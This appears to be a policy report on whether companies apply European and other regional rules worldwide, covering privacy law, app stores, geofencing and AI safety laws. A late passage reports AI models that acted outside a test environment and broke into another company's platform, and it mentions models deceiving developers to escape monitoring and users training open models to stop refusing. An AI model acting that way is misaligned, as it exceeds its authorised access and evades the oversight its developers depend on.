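Shared suppliers could also explain part of the fall. Advertising code on a page often contacts other companies, and the site's owner may not know which ones. If an advertising firm dropped some of those partners worldwide because of the GDPR, the number of connections would fall on every site that used its code, even if the sites' owners did nothing. Makers of military electronics were affected in a similar way when their suppliers stopped offering leaded parts. This explanation fits a fall that was sudden and came mostly from less popular sites, which probably rely more on ready-made tools.

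The evidence doesn't settle the matter, because records of connections between websites and suppliers don't show which side ended them. Peukert and colleagues found no significant change on piracy sites, which counts against the supplier explanation if those sites use the same advertising firms as other sites. Many probably don't, since large advertisers tend to avoid piracy sites.

If suppliers matter, the GDPR may have slightly increased the influence of the largest one. Google's services also lost some connections, but its market share rose by about 0.3 percentage points from 29.7 percent. So whether millions of small websites follow a European rule may depend partly on whether Google changes a product everywhere or only in Europe.

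### What visitors see in different places

Many websites show cookie consent notices because of two EU laws. The ePrivacy Directive requires a site to get consent before storing cookies it doesn't strictly need, and the GDPR sets the conditions for valid consent.

In *Cross-Jurisdictional Compliance with Privacy Laws*, Smeets, Campobasso and Zannone tested whether websites change their privacy notices depending on the visitor's location. They opened 535 news, shopping and government sites through connections in the EU, Britain, Canada and California. They checked whether each site loaded, showed a consent notice and had a "Do Not Sell or Share My Personal Information" link, which California requires from many companies. At least one of these differed by location on 138 sites, or 25.8 percent. The share was 45.1 percent for American sites and 10.7 percent for EU sites.

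Smeets and colleagues conclude that websites adapt to the visitor's location rather than applying the strictest rule. This conclusion is a little strong, since three-quarters of the sites showed no difference by location. But those sites include some that showed no notice to anyone, and government sites, which have little reason to tailor a page for foreigners. The researchers also recorded only whether a notice appeared, so two notices counted as the same even if only one had a button for refusing cookies.

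The American sites offer a better test. Of these 122 sites, 46 showed a consent notice to visitors from the EU and only 21 showed one to visitors from Canada, so at least 25 of the 46 left it out for Canadians. Canada also requires consent, but its law often treats people as having agreed unless they object. Of 215 sites from the EU, 189 showed the notice to visitors from the EU and 184 to visitors from Canada. The GDPR binds businesses in the EU wherever their visitors are, so these sites weren't levelling up.

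All four places in the study have privacy laws that cover commercial websites. A visitor from an American state without such a law might have seen even fewer notices, so the study probably understates how much sites vary. The earlier studies that Smeets and colleagues review had mixed results. One found that sites commonly asked for consent to cookies only when the visitor came from the EU. In another, the ending of a site's address, such as .de or .fr, predicted notices better than the visitor's location, although location mattered for .com sites.

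Even for visits from the EU, where the rules applied, 97.8 percent of the sites failed at least one requirement. The test had up to 25 requirements, including readable text and a suitable font size, so a minor fault was enough to fail. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis also found imperfect compliance with the GDPR in EU-facing policies. To judge whether a company has levelled up, it is therefore better to compare its treatment of Americans with its treatment of Europeans than with the text of the law. Equal treatment alone doesn't show that a company has extended the GDPR's protections to Americans, however, because a site may ignore cookie refusals from both groups.

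### What companies did when people asked for their data

In *Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests* (2021), Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues tested conduct directly by having people in Canada and the EU request their personal data from 35 airlines and social media companies. The companies replied to about two-thirds of the requests, and a full reply typically took about two months, twice the time the law allowed.

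Twenty companies received requests from both Europe and Canada, and 12 of them sent the same or nearly the same reply to each. Of the other eight, four gave the European participant the more helpful reply and four gave it to the Canadian. How persistent participants were seemed to matter more than where they lived. United Airlines sent data to the European participant, who had tried a web form, a telephone call and an email before posting a letter to its American headquarters. It sent nothing to the Canadian, who had emailed a general address once and given up.

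Canadians already had a right to see their data under a law in force since 2001, so a company that answered them was obeying Canadian law. The GDPR may still have made companies obey it better. Mahieu and colleagues compared the replies with those from studies in 2013 and estimated an 82 percent chance that replies outside the GDPR's reach had improved. This is suggestive at best, because the earlier Canadian study covered only 11 requests, all to social media companies, and much else could have changed in five years.

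One likely reason for similar treatment is that most of the social media companies had tools that let users download their own data. Once such a tool exists, offering it in another country costs very little. Twitter's reply covered 17 categories of data in the earlier study and 43 in the later one.

Microsoft made one of the clearest promises to level up when it announced in May 2018 that it would extend the main GDPR rights, including access, correction and deletion, to its consumer customers worldwide. In the test by Mahieu and colleagues, Microsoft gave a log of internet addresses to the European participant but not the Canadian. Google did the reverse. The researchers attribute such differences to the individual employees who answered, and a single pair of replies can't show that Microsoft broke its promise. A stronger test would be to ask Microsoft to delete data about customers in several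 places where no law requires it to, then check whether it did.

### Which privacy duties spread

Rights that each customer has to claim mostly stayed in Europe. A company handles deletion requests one at a time, so it can check where each person lives before agreeing, and refusing lets it keep data that may be worth money. The right to access one's data spread further, at least to Canada, but Canadians already had that right, and a single download tool could serve everyone. American sites also often showed consent notices only in places that required them, since companies can program a site to show one or not as the page loads.

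Duties that affected a website's basic structure spread further, but the reduction in outside connections was small and didn't last everywhere. Duties governing a company's internal practices may have spread more. For example, the GDPR requires some companies to appoint a data protection officer, and one privacy team can review a product for every market. The legal scholars Meg Leta Jones and Margot Kaminski, whom Frankenreiter cites, expect companies to extend such routines to people outside the EU more readily than they extend individual rights. That is plausible, but outsiders can rarely see these routines, and none of the studies above measured them directly.

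If the EU created another privacy right that customers had to claim, a reasonable starting estimate would be a one-in-five chance that a popular American site offering it to Europeans would also offer it to Americans. The estimate should be higher for a dating service, one of the largest technology companies or a firm with staff in Europe. It should be lower if the right would prevent the company from using data in a valuable way.

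## The record on software features offered in one region only

Since March 2024 Apple has let iPhone owners in the EU install apps from other companies' stores, because EU law requires it. iPhone owners in the United States still can't do this, although their phones run the same operating system. Apple had switched to the EU's required charging port worldwide six months earlier, but permission to use other stores is a setting it can turn on by country.

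### How a service works out where a user is

Geofencing means changing or blocking a service according to where the user appears to be. A company can use several signals, often in combination.

| Signal | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Network (IP) address | Roughly where the connection joins the internet | A virtual private network (VPN) can route traffic through another country |
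| Account country | The country the user chose when signing up | The user may have moved, or picked another country on purpose |
| Billing details | The country of the bank that issued the card | People keep foreign cards, and a free service may have no card on file |
| App store region | Which country's store supplies the device | It usually follows the account country and shares its errors |
| Device location | Where the device is, from satellites, Wi-Fi networks and phone masts | The user may refuse to share it with an app or website |

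To locate a user, websites usually start with the network address, because every connection has one. They look it up in a commercial database that assigns a location to each block of addresses. In *Lost in the Prefix*, Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026) checked four of these databases against 37,302 observations from known locations in 175 countries. Each database gave the wrong country less than 1 percent of the time.

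The databases were much less accurate at locating users within a country. The median error was 3 to 16 kilometres on fixed lines but 179 to 207 kilometres on mobile networks, where one block of addresses often serves people spread over a large area. Network addresses therefore work well for applying a rule to a whole country but are unreliable for applying one to a single American state.

Marques and Gasser (2026), in *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers*, found more mistakes. They timed signals to millions of addresses and checked whether each database's answer was physically possible, given how fast light travels through fibre. The country was possible for 94 to 99 percent of addresses in the older numbering system, IPv4, but for only 81 to 89 percent in the newer one, IPv6. Many of these addresses belonged to routers and large internet services, so the figures probably overstate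 the errors for ordinary users. (Both researchers work for IPinfo, the database that came out best.)

Neither study shows how often people evade a geofence on purpose. Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that appeared in several places, partly to exclude VPNs.

A company sets up its geofence according to which mistake it more wants to avoid. If it fears a fine for missing a European user, it can apply the EU rule whenever any signal places the user in Europe. If the rule gives users something the company would rather not offer, it can apply the rule only when all the signals place the user there.

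### Rival app stores

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), adopted in 2022, places special duties on "gatekeepers", the companies that run the largest digital platforms. The act requires Apple to allow rival app stores, downloads from developers' websites and other companies' payment systems.

To install apps from a rival store, a customer must have an account set to an EU country and be physically in the EU, according to Apple's *About alternative app distribution*. The phone checks its location and sends Apple only the eligibility result. AppleInsider noted at the launch that changing an account's country takes little effort, but that a VPN doesn't get around the location check. People who leave the EU can keep using the apps they have, but they can't install new ones from a rival store, and updates stop after 90 days. iMore reported that the limit was originally 30 days.

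Levelling up to the EU rule worldwide would have put far more of Apple's revenue at risk than complying only in the EU. Apple takes a commission of up to 30 percent on many sales through its own store, and its finance chief told investors in February 2024 that the EU accounted for about 7 percent of the store's revenue. Apple also tried to keep some income from rival stores inside the EU. Under its early terms, set out in *Getting started as an alternative app marketplace in the European Union*, it charged their operators €0.50 for each customer's first installation of the store in a year.

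Microsoft also varies Windows by region. Because of the DMA, it lets users in the European Economic Area uninstall its Edge browser. It identifies these users by the region they chose when setting up the computer, and anyone who wants to change that region for this purpose has to reset the computer.

In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that much of the DMA, and of a companion law on online content, would have no strong effect on what firms did outside Europe, because separate versions might be cheap and the banned conduct might be very profitable. They have been right about app stores so far. By September 2026, Apple allowed rival stores in only two countries outside Europe, Japan and Brazil. It did so in Japan to comply with a law on smartphone competition, and in Brazil under a settlement with the competition authority.

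They also thought that other governments might well adopt similar rules, and Japan's law fits that prediction. But Apple does not offer the same version everywhere that requires rival app stores. Only customers in the EU can use rival stores on an iPad or download apps directly from a developer's website. Japan and Brazil can write their own variations, unlike the American states that copied California's car standards, so each new country that requires rival stores may give Apple another version to maintain.

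Apple has extended one European concession to other countries. In July 2024 it settled a separate EU competition case by promising rival payment apps in Europe free access to the iPhone's contactless payment technology. A month later it announced that developers in the United States, Britain and five other countries would also get access, but would have to pay fees. The US Justice Department had already sued Apple over its treatment of rival digital wallets, among other things, so pressure at home may explain the wider access just as well as the European case does.

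### Features that Europeans had to wait for

The DMA also requires Apple to make some features of its devices work with other companies' products. Apple could build an open version of a feature for Europe alone, but it has sometimes withheld the feature there instead. In *The Digital Markets Act's impacts on EU users* (2025), Apple listed four examples: iPhone Mirroring, which lets people control their phone from a Mac; Live Translation with AirPods; and two Maps features, Visited Places and Preferred Routes, that store location data.

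Apple said it had not found a way to open iPhone Mirroring or the Maps features to other companies without exposing users' data, and that the European Commission had rejected its proposed changes. Apple was also asking the EU to repeal the law, so it had a strong interest in blaming the law for the delay. Fortune (2025) reported that the Commission replied that it had "absolutely no intention" of repealing it. An outsider can't tell from Apple's statement how much of the delay was technical and how much was bargaining.

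Withholding a feature costs a firm much less than withholding a product. Apple would lose enormous profits if it stopped selling iPhones in Europe, but it probably loses very few sales there by withholding iPhone Mirroring. In the earlier calculation, S is tiny for a single feature, so even moderately expensive compliance may not be worthwhile. Levelling up would cost more still, because if any laptop could mirror an iPhone, customers everywhere would have one less reason to buy a Mac.

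Delays vary in length. Apple brought Live Translation with AirPods to the EU in December 2025, about three months after its launch elsewhere. iPhone Mirroring had already been unavailable there for a year when Apple published its list. Apple expected the list to grow and told the Commission that the law might also affect hardware launches, according to 9to5Mac. A forecast that Apple will "withhold" a feature from the EU therefore needs to include a date until which the feature will remain unavailable there.

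### Search results and the right to be forgotten

In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name. Google removed such links from its European sites, such as google.fr, but not from google.com. In May 2015 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, ordered Google to remove them from every version of its search engine. Google refused. It later offered to hide the links from anyone searching from the requester's home country, whichever version they used, but the CNIL considered this insufficient and fined Google €100,000 in March 2016.

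The dispute reached the CJEU, which decided it in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 24 September 2019*, usually called *Google v CNIL* by lawyers. The court held that EU law required Google to remove the links from the versions of its search engine for all EU countries, but not worldwide. Where necessary, Google also had to take measures that would prevent or at least "seriously discourage" people searching from the EU from reaching the links.

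By then Google had changed its geofence. Someone in Paris had been able to see the removed links by choosing a non-European version of the site, but now Google chose the version according to where the user appeared to be, whatever address they typed. The CJEU left it to the French court to decide whether this was effective enough, but the CJEU's wording shows that a geofence doesn't have to be perfect. This supports Siegmann and Anderljung's expectation that regulators would accept a good-faith effort, at least for this right.

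All versions of Google's search engine drew on the same databases and index, so removing a link everywhere would have been about as easy as hiding it in Europe. Engineering effort therefore can't explain why Google limited removals to Europe. Google argued that worldwide removal would restrict freedom of expression and interfere with other countries' affairs. Removing links worldwide would probably also have made it harder for Google to refuse the next government that asked for the same.

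The ruling does not guarantee that firms can always limit a change to one region. The CJEU said that the EU could pass a law requiring worldwide removal of search results, and that a national authority could still order it in a particular case after weighing privacy against freedom of information. The legal commentary *Google v. CNIL* also reads the judgment as limiting the right to the EU while treating a global version as legitimate. If Google obeyed such an order abroad, that would not count as levelling up, because Google would be legally required to do it.

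### Encrypted storage in Britain

In February 2025 The Washington Post reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to access data that customers anywhere in the world store in iCloud, Apple's online storage service. A later court filing confirmed the order's worldwide reach, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. When customers use Apple's Advanced Data Protection option, Apple can't read most of their iCloud data, even with a warrant, because it is encrypted with keys that exist only on the customers' own devices.

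Apple stopped offering the option to new users in Britain later that month but kept it everywhere else. Apple lists ten kinds of data that lost the extra protection, including backups, photos and notes. Another 15 kinds, such as health data and saved passwords, remained end-to-end encrypted by default, as did iMessage and FaceTime. Apple refused to weaken the product outside Britain, although the order appears to have demanded more than it did.

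The British government then narrowed its demand. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand for Americans, JURIST reported. Privacy International, a campaign group that is also suing, cites press reports from October in its timeline, *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. According to those reports, the government had withdrawn the original order and issued another aimed at British users. A tribunal dismissed Apple's legal challenge because circumstances had changed, and by August 2026 Apple had filed a new one.

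On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed for the first time that the government had given Apple such an order (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). It has not yet decided whether the order is lawful, and a full hearing should follow in the first half of 2027. Two days after the ruling, new users in Britain still couldn't turn the option on, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

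Martin writes that Apple appears to have complied in effect by withdrawing the option. It is less clear that Apple has complied for people who were already using it. Apple can't switch it off for them because it doesn't have their keys. Apple said in 2025 that it would give them a period to switch it off themselves, but 21 months later it had apparently set no deadline. A company can easily stop offering a feature in one country, but may have trouble removing it for people who already have it.

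### What favours splitting and what works against it

A firm can easily limit a feature to one region when the change comes late and the geofence is reliable, but it still needs a reason to do so. Companies that could easily restrict a data download tool to one country often don't. Apple and Google had more to lose from applying changes worldwide. Rival app stores threatened Apple's commissions, and access to encrypted storage threatened its reputation for security. For Google, worldwide removal would have let one country's law determine what people in other countries could find.

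Regional versions take extra work to maintain because engineers have to retest each one whenever the operating system changes, which gives firms a reason not to split a product. Apple said in 2025 that its teams were spending "thousands of hours" on bringing new features to the EU while meeting the DMA's requirements. It gave no breakdown, and a single global version would also have needed much of that work. But a firm that has built one geofence can reuse it. Apple applies the same two tests, account country and physical location, in the EU, Japan and Brazil.

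User complaints can lead a firm to adopt the stricter standard elsewhere or help it oppose the rule. Publicity about Johnson & Johnson's two versions of its baby shampoo pushed the company to reformulate. In 2025, by contrast, Apple told Europeans who were missing features to blame the law. A firm has less to fear from complaints if customers in the strict market are the ones who feel deprived, and it may use their anger to lobby for a weaker rule.

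As more countries copy a strict law, levelling up should eventually become cheaper, as it can for cars. That hasn't yet happened with app stores, partly because the United States, Apple's largest market, has no such law. Britain passed its own digital markets law in 2024, but that law leaves the regulator to decide what each company must do, and Apple does not allow rival app stores there either.

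If a new national or EU rule would cost a large platform significant revenue, and the platform could comply by changing a setting for that region, a reasonable starting estimate is about an 85 percent chance that it will not apply the rule elsewhere within two years unless another government requires it. This figure is a judgement rather than a measured rate, and it may be too high, since the companies' resistance is what made these disputes well known.

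## AI requirements that attach to the developer or the model

Apple can limit rival app stores to Europe because an iPhone can detect its location. An AI company can't vary a model's training by the customer's location, because it does most of the training before any customer uses the model. It could train a separate model for other markets, but for the largest models that may cost more than $100 million. Some laws also cover the company's conduct worldwide, so training a separate model would not avoid them.

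### How a company makes an AI model

The developer of a large language model first collects an enormous amount of text, code and images, and removes duplicates, junk and anything it doesn't want the model to learn. In pre-training, thousands of specialised chips then process this data for weeks or months. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and the training software adjusts billions of stored numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. In practice the weights are the model, since anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run it.

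Pre-training gives a model broad knowledge but leaves it poor at following instructions. The developer therefore trains it further, using examples of good answers and rewards for answers that people or software rate highly. The model also learns to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a bomb. This further training changes the same weights that pre-training set.

Developers test a model throughout development and again before release. Some tests measure how useful it is, and others check for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon.

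The developer can release the model in an app, through a programming interface (API) that lets other companies' software send it requests, or as a download of the weights. With an app or an API, the weights usually stay on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, so the developer can still change or block the service in one country. Developers also use new models themselves before release, often to write software or help with research.

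### What triggers each law

| Law | What brings a company under it | Training compute, in operations | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Offering the model in the EU | Roughly 10²³ or more | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Offering the model in the EU | More than 10²⁵ | Same |
| California's SB 53 | Training a frontier model; the heaviest duties also need revenue above $500 million | More than 10²⁶ | In force since 1 January 2026 |
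| New York's RAISE Act | As in California, but the model needs a link to New York | More than 10²⁶ | In force from 1 January 2027 |

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for estimating it is to multiply the number of weights by the number of pieces of text in the training data, then by six. A model with 500 billion weights and 20 trillion pieces of text would need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for the EU's stricter rules to apply but not California's or New York's.

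The EU's duties begin when a company, wherever it is based, places a model on the market, which the AI Act defines as "the first making available of" the model "on the Union market". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include examples such as offering a model through an API or a website chatbot, or uploading it to a public repository.

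Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It must also document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it, though some open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) counts 12 developers that have probably passed the 10²⁵ threshold, seven of them American and one European.

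A voluntary Code of Practice, which most of the leading American developers have signed, describes how to meet these duties. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk and calls for testing throughout a model's life. A company that doesn't sign has to persuade the Commission that it complies in some other way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

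California's law instead applies to frontier developers. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". All frontier developers must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

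New York copied most of California's definitions but added a territorial limit. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

### When compliance isn't levelling up

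Suppose a company in San Francisco sells one of its largest models only in Brazil. If it is a large developer under SB 53, its safety framework has to cover that model too, because the act refers to all the company's frontier models and doesn't mention where customers live. The company would only be obeying the law, though an observer might mistake this for levelling up. California would struggle to enforce the act against a developer with no staff, assets or customers in the state.

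The EU's rules also apply to conduct abroad once a company offers the model in Europe. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its main pre-training run. A company that trains a model in Texas and plans to sell it in Europe therefore has to assess the risks during training and protect the weights on American servers. Under the AI Act's preamble, the copyright duty likewise applies wherever the training takes place.

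Developers can still level up where these laws don't apply. A developer could follow the EU's Code for a model it never offers in Europe, or publish a Californian-style framework even though its revenue of $200 million is below the threshold that requires one. Large developers also have some choice under SB 53, which requires them to describe their safeguards and follow what they have written, but mostly doesn't say which safeguards to adopt. A company could openly state that it applies a particular safeguard only in Europe.

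The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports this approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules. Under this approach, the existence of a framework gives a forecaster little evidence about levelling up. The big developers also had frameworks before any law required them, as legislators acknowledged in SB 53, so finding one on a company's website doesn't even show that the law had an effect.

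Illinois has passed a third state law of this kind, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "a de facto national compliance standard" because developers offer the same models throughout the country. That may describe the result accurately, but state law requires most of this compliance. A better test of voluntary conduct would come if Congress overrode these laws, which a Senate draft would do, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Any company that still followed the state rules in full would then be doing so by choice, unless the new federal law required the same things.

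### What a second version would be

A requirement is separable if a firm can meet it in one market without changing what it does in others. The table applies this test to nine requirements, ignoring for now whether a law already covers the firm's conduct worldwide. The costs are rough judgements.

| Requirement | Second version | Where the fork lies | Extra cost of the second version | Separable? |
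|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Another model, trained on the unfiltered data | Before or during pre-training | Up to a whole training run | Rarely |
| Training a model to refuse | Another set of weights from the same pre-trained model | Near the end of training | Thousands to millions of dollars, plus testing | Yes |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | An untested copy of the same model | None | None, but it saves nothing either | No |
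| Securing weights | A less protected copy | At the data centre | Little, but it defeats the purpose | No |
| Safety framework | Other procedures for some models or markets | In the company's management | Duplicate rules and staff | Partly |
| Incident reports | Silence towards other governments | After the incident | Almost none | Yes |
| Documentation | Papers that only some regulators or customers receive | After the company writes them | Almost none | Yes, unless the law requires publication |
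| Outside audits | Models or offices that the auditor doesn't check | When the company agrees the audit's scope | Small | Partly |
| Limits on internal use | Looser rules for staff elsewhere | In the company's access controls | Small | Partly |

### Retraining and further training

In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published an unusually detailed breakdown of training costs in its technical report on DeepSeek-V3. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, pre-training the model cost $5.33 million, and further training to shape its behaviour cost about $10,000, roughly one five-hundredth as much. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek reported a cost of $294,000 for turning the same pre-trained model into R1, which reasons at length before it answers. None of these figures includes salaries or earlier experiments.

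By the rule of thumb above, DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to pre-train, which is below even the EU's systemic-risk threshold. At DeepSeek-V3's price per operation, a model at California's threshold of 10²⁶ would cost about $160 million. New York's legislators seem to have had a similar figure in mind, because their original bill combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a requirement that the computing cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

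A developer may have a cheaper way to comply with one market's rule on training data than pre-training two separate models, since adding knowledge to a model is easier than removing it. It could pre-train one model on data filtered to meet the rule, copy it, and train the copy on the removed material for other markets. The savings depend on how much material the filter removed.

Even if a second training run is unavoidable, a company might pay for it. For example, a developer with 400 million users outside the EU might face costs of $200 million to train, test and maintain a second model, plus $50 million in legal and reputational risk. (These figures are invented.) If a European copyright rule made the model so much worse that the company lost $1 a year per user, levelling up would cost $400 million, and the company would do better to spend the $250 million on a second model. If the EU required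 it to filter out instructions for growing dangerous viruses, the loss might be two cents per user, or $8 million, and the company would use the filtered model everywhere.

Safety filters of this kind seem to need little extra computing and do little harm to a model's other abilities. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training, and they saw no loss of ability on unrelated tasks. But their models were much smaller than commercial ones, and a filter could do more damage in a field where harmful and useful knowledge overlap more.

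If a rule requires training a model to refuse some requests, a developer can make a separate version after pre-training, which usually costs much less than pre-training a second model. But the training that follows pre-training can also be expensive. xAI said in July 2025 that it had used about as much computing on the reward-based training of its Grok 4 model as on pre-training. A company in that position would want to do the expensive training once and vary only the last stage.

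It would also have to test and update both versions. This work recurs with every release, and AI companies now release new models every few months.

The Commission's guidelines also create a difficulty for a developer that makes two versions from one pre-training run, because they treat all of the developer's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle. On this reading, an American version that refuses fewer requests would still be part of the model offered in Europe, and the duty to assess and reduce the model's risks might cover that version too. This reading is untested. The guidelines are not binding, and the Act addresses risks in the EU, so the Commission may not care about a difference that has no effect on Europeans.

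### Knowing about a danger and acting on it

A company that has tested its model for one market gains nothing by leaving it untested for another, because the results apply to every copy. If testing shows that the model can help an amateur make a nerve agent, that is true wherever the model is sold. Users outside the strict market get a tested model without the company making a separate decision, so a forecast that "the company will test the model it sells worldwide" is almost certain to be correct.

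The company can still respond to the test result differently in each market. It might block dangerous chemistry questions only for European users, or give its European version stricter final training. A forecast should therefore name the safeguard as well as the test.

For the most serious risks, a safeguard that applies only in Europe may not satisfy the European Commission. Someone elsewhere could use the unprotected version to plan an attack in Europe, so the Commission would have good grounds to reject the safeguard as inadequate. The argument is weaker when the harm falls only on the user, as when a chatbot gives someone poor financial advice.

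Publishing test results also increases R, the expected cost of treating customers differently. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments before or when it releases a new frontier model. California has no power to require safeguards in India, but if the summary describes a serious danger and the company leaves a safeguard off there, journalists and lawyers in India can read about that danger.

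A developer can use one set of tests for every market only if the versions it releases are similar enough. A version that refuses less, or that can also run programs and browse the web, may be able to do harm that the tested version couldn't. The developer then needs to run new tests, which add to the cost of releasing different versions in different markets.

### Security, management and paperwork

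Developers can't usefully secure a model's weights in one market only, because a thief could steal a less protected copy elsewhere. The Code requires protection against theft and unauthorised release throughout a model's life, and covers physical security and dishonest employees as well as hacking, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

Much the same applies to rules about who is in charge of safety. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains the part of the Code that requires a developer to decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who checks that it is being done. These people also need enough money, staff, information and computing power. A company could in theory set all this up only for models it sells in Europe, but it usually sells the same models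 in America, and the same engineers work on them.

What triggers a legal duty can be a misleading guide to what the company has to change. The EU's duty starts with a model on the European market, but to comply, the company has to organise its staff in a certain way.

Reports are much easier to confine to one jurisdiction. After a critical safety incident, a frontier developer has 15 days to tell California and will have 72 hours to tell New York. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The company can send these reports without telling any other government. But it can't easily confine its system for noticing incidents, which has to be fast enough for the shortest deadline.

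Documentation becomes available in other countries when the law requires companies to publish it. A company can give its technical file only to European regulators, but once it puts its training-data summary on a website, Americans can read it too. California law also requires large developers to publish their frameworks, but lets them send assessments of risks from internal use to the state in confidence. The availability of a public document abroad is therefore poor evidence that a company chose to level up. It would be good evidence if the company voluntarily gave a confidential file to a government that had no right to demand it.

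According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the first state to require an annual outside audit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and frameworks don't become compulsory until a year later. A developer that has one framework for all its models can't easily have the auditor examine only the part that applies in Illinois. But it can limit the audit to what Illinois law requires and leave out, for example, its compliance with EU copyright law. A forecast about audits should therefore specify what the auditor will check and who will see the findings.

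### Before a model reaches the strict market

A developer can launch a model in the United States and bring it to Europe six months later, or never. Such withholding weakens a rule that depends on placing the model on the EU market. The AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold, and the Commission expects companies to estimate this before the main training run. But the Commission describes the duty to notify as applying to models that companies intend to offer in the EU, so a developer that hasn't decided whether to launch there could argue that it has nothing to report yet.

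A developer might try to avoid New York's law by blocking users in the state and keeping its engineers out of it. It would lose a valuable market, and IP addresses are too unreliable to keep all New Yorkers out. The same approach wouldn't avoid California's SB 53, which requires a report when a developer first makes a model available to outsiders and doesn't specify where.

A company can also do harm with a model before releasing it. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. The Commission's guidelines narrow this exclusion by treating a model as placed on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that helps run a service for customers would probably count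 as placed on the market, but one that only helps researchers design its successor might not.

This gap became a practical problem in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had acted outside a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, objected that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese report on the EU's enforcement). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

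California and New York require a large developer's framework to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. But the duty to report incidents is narrow. Most reportable events involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, though a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count if this clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. A developer might not have to report a break-in at another company that hurt nobody.

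If a law restricted only what employees in one country could do with an unreleased model, a developer could move the work to an office in another country, as firms short of finance moved production out of California. A developer could avoid a rule covering all its internal use, in any country, only by moving the whole company beyond the regulator's reach.

### Weights that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the controls that make geofencing possible. A downloaded model runs on the user's own computer without an account, a payment card or a connection to the developer. The developer can block European IP addresses from its download page, but someone in Canada can copy the files and upload them elsewhere. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can't take back the copies.

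Users can also train the model to stop refusing requests, which takes little training, for the same reason that teaching it to refuse did. Filtering the training data protects a downloadable model better, because the model never learns the filtered knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models withstood further training on as much as 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. A determined group with more data could probably still teach a model what the filter had removed.

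A licence can forbid people in the EU to use the model, but it can't stop them. Its main effect is on who has the provider's legal duties. Suppose an American developer releases a model outside the EU, and a German company builds it into a product and sells it in Germany. The Commission's guidelines normally treat the American developer as the provider. But if the developer has excluded use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in other companies' products, the German company becomes the provider.

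The German company would then have to document a model it didn't train and summarise data it may never have seen. Many businesses would choose another model, so the licence could keep a product out of the European market even though Europeans can easily obtain the files.

A developer that only partly excludes the EU may keep its duties as provider. In September 2024, Meta released Llama 3.2 under terms that denied the licence for its image-reading models to people living in the EU and companies based there, but let Europeans use products that other companies had built with the models. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, an exclusion with this exception would probably leave Meta as the provider when such a product went on sale in the EU.

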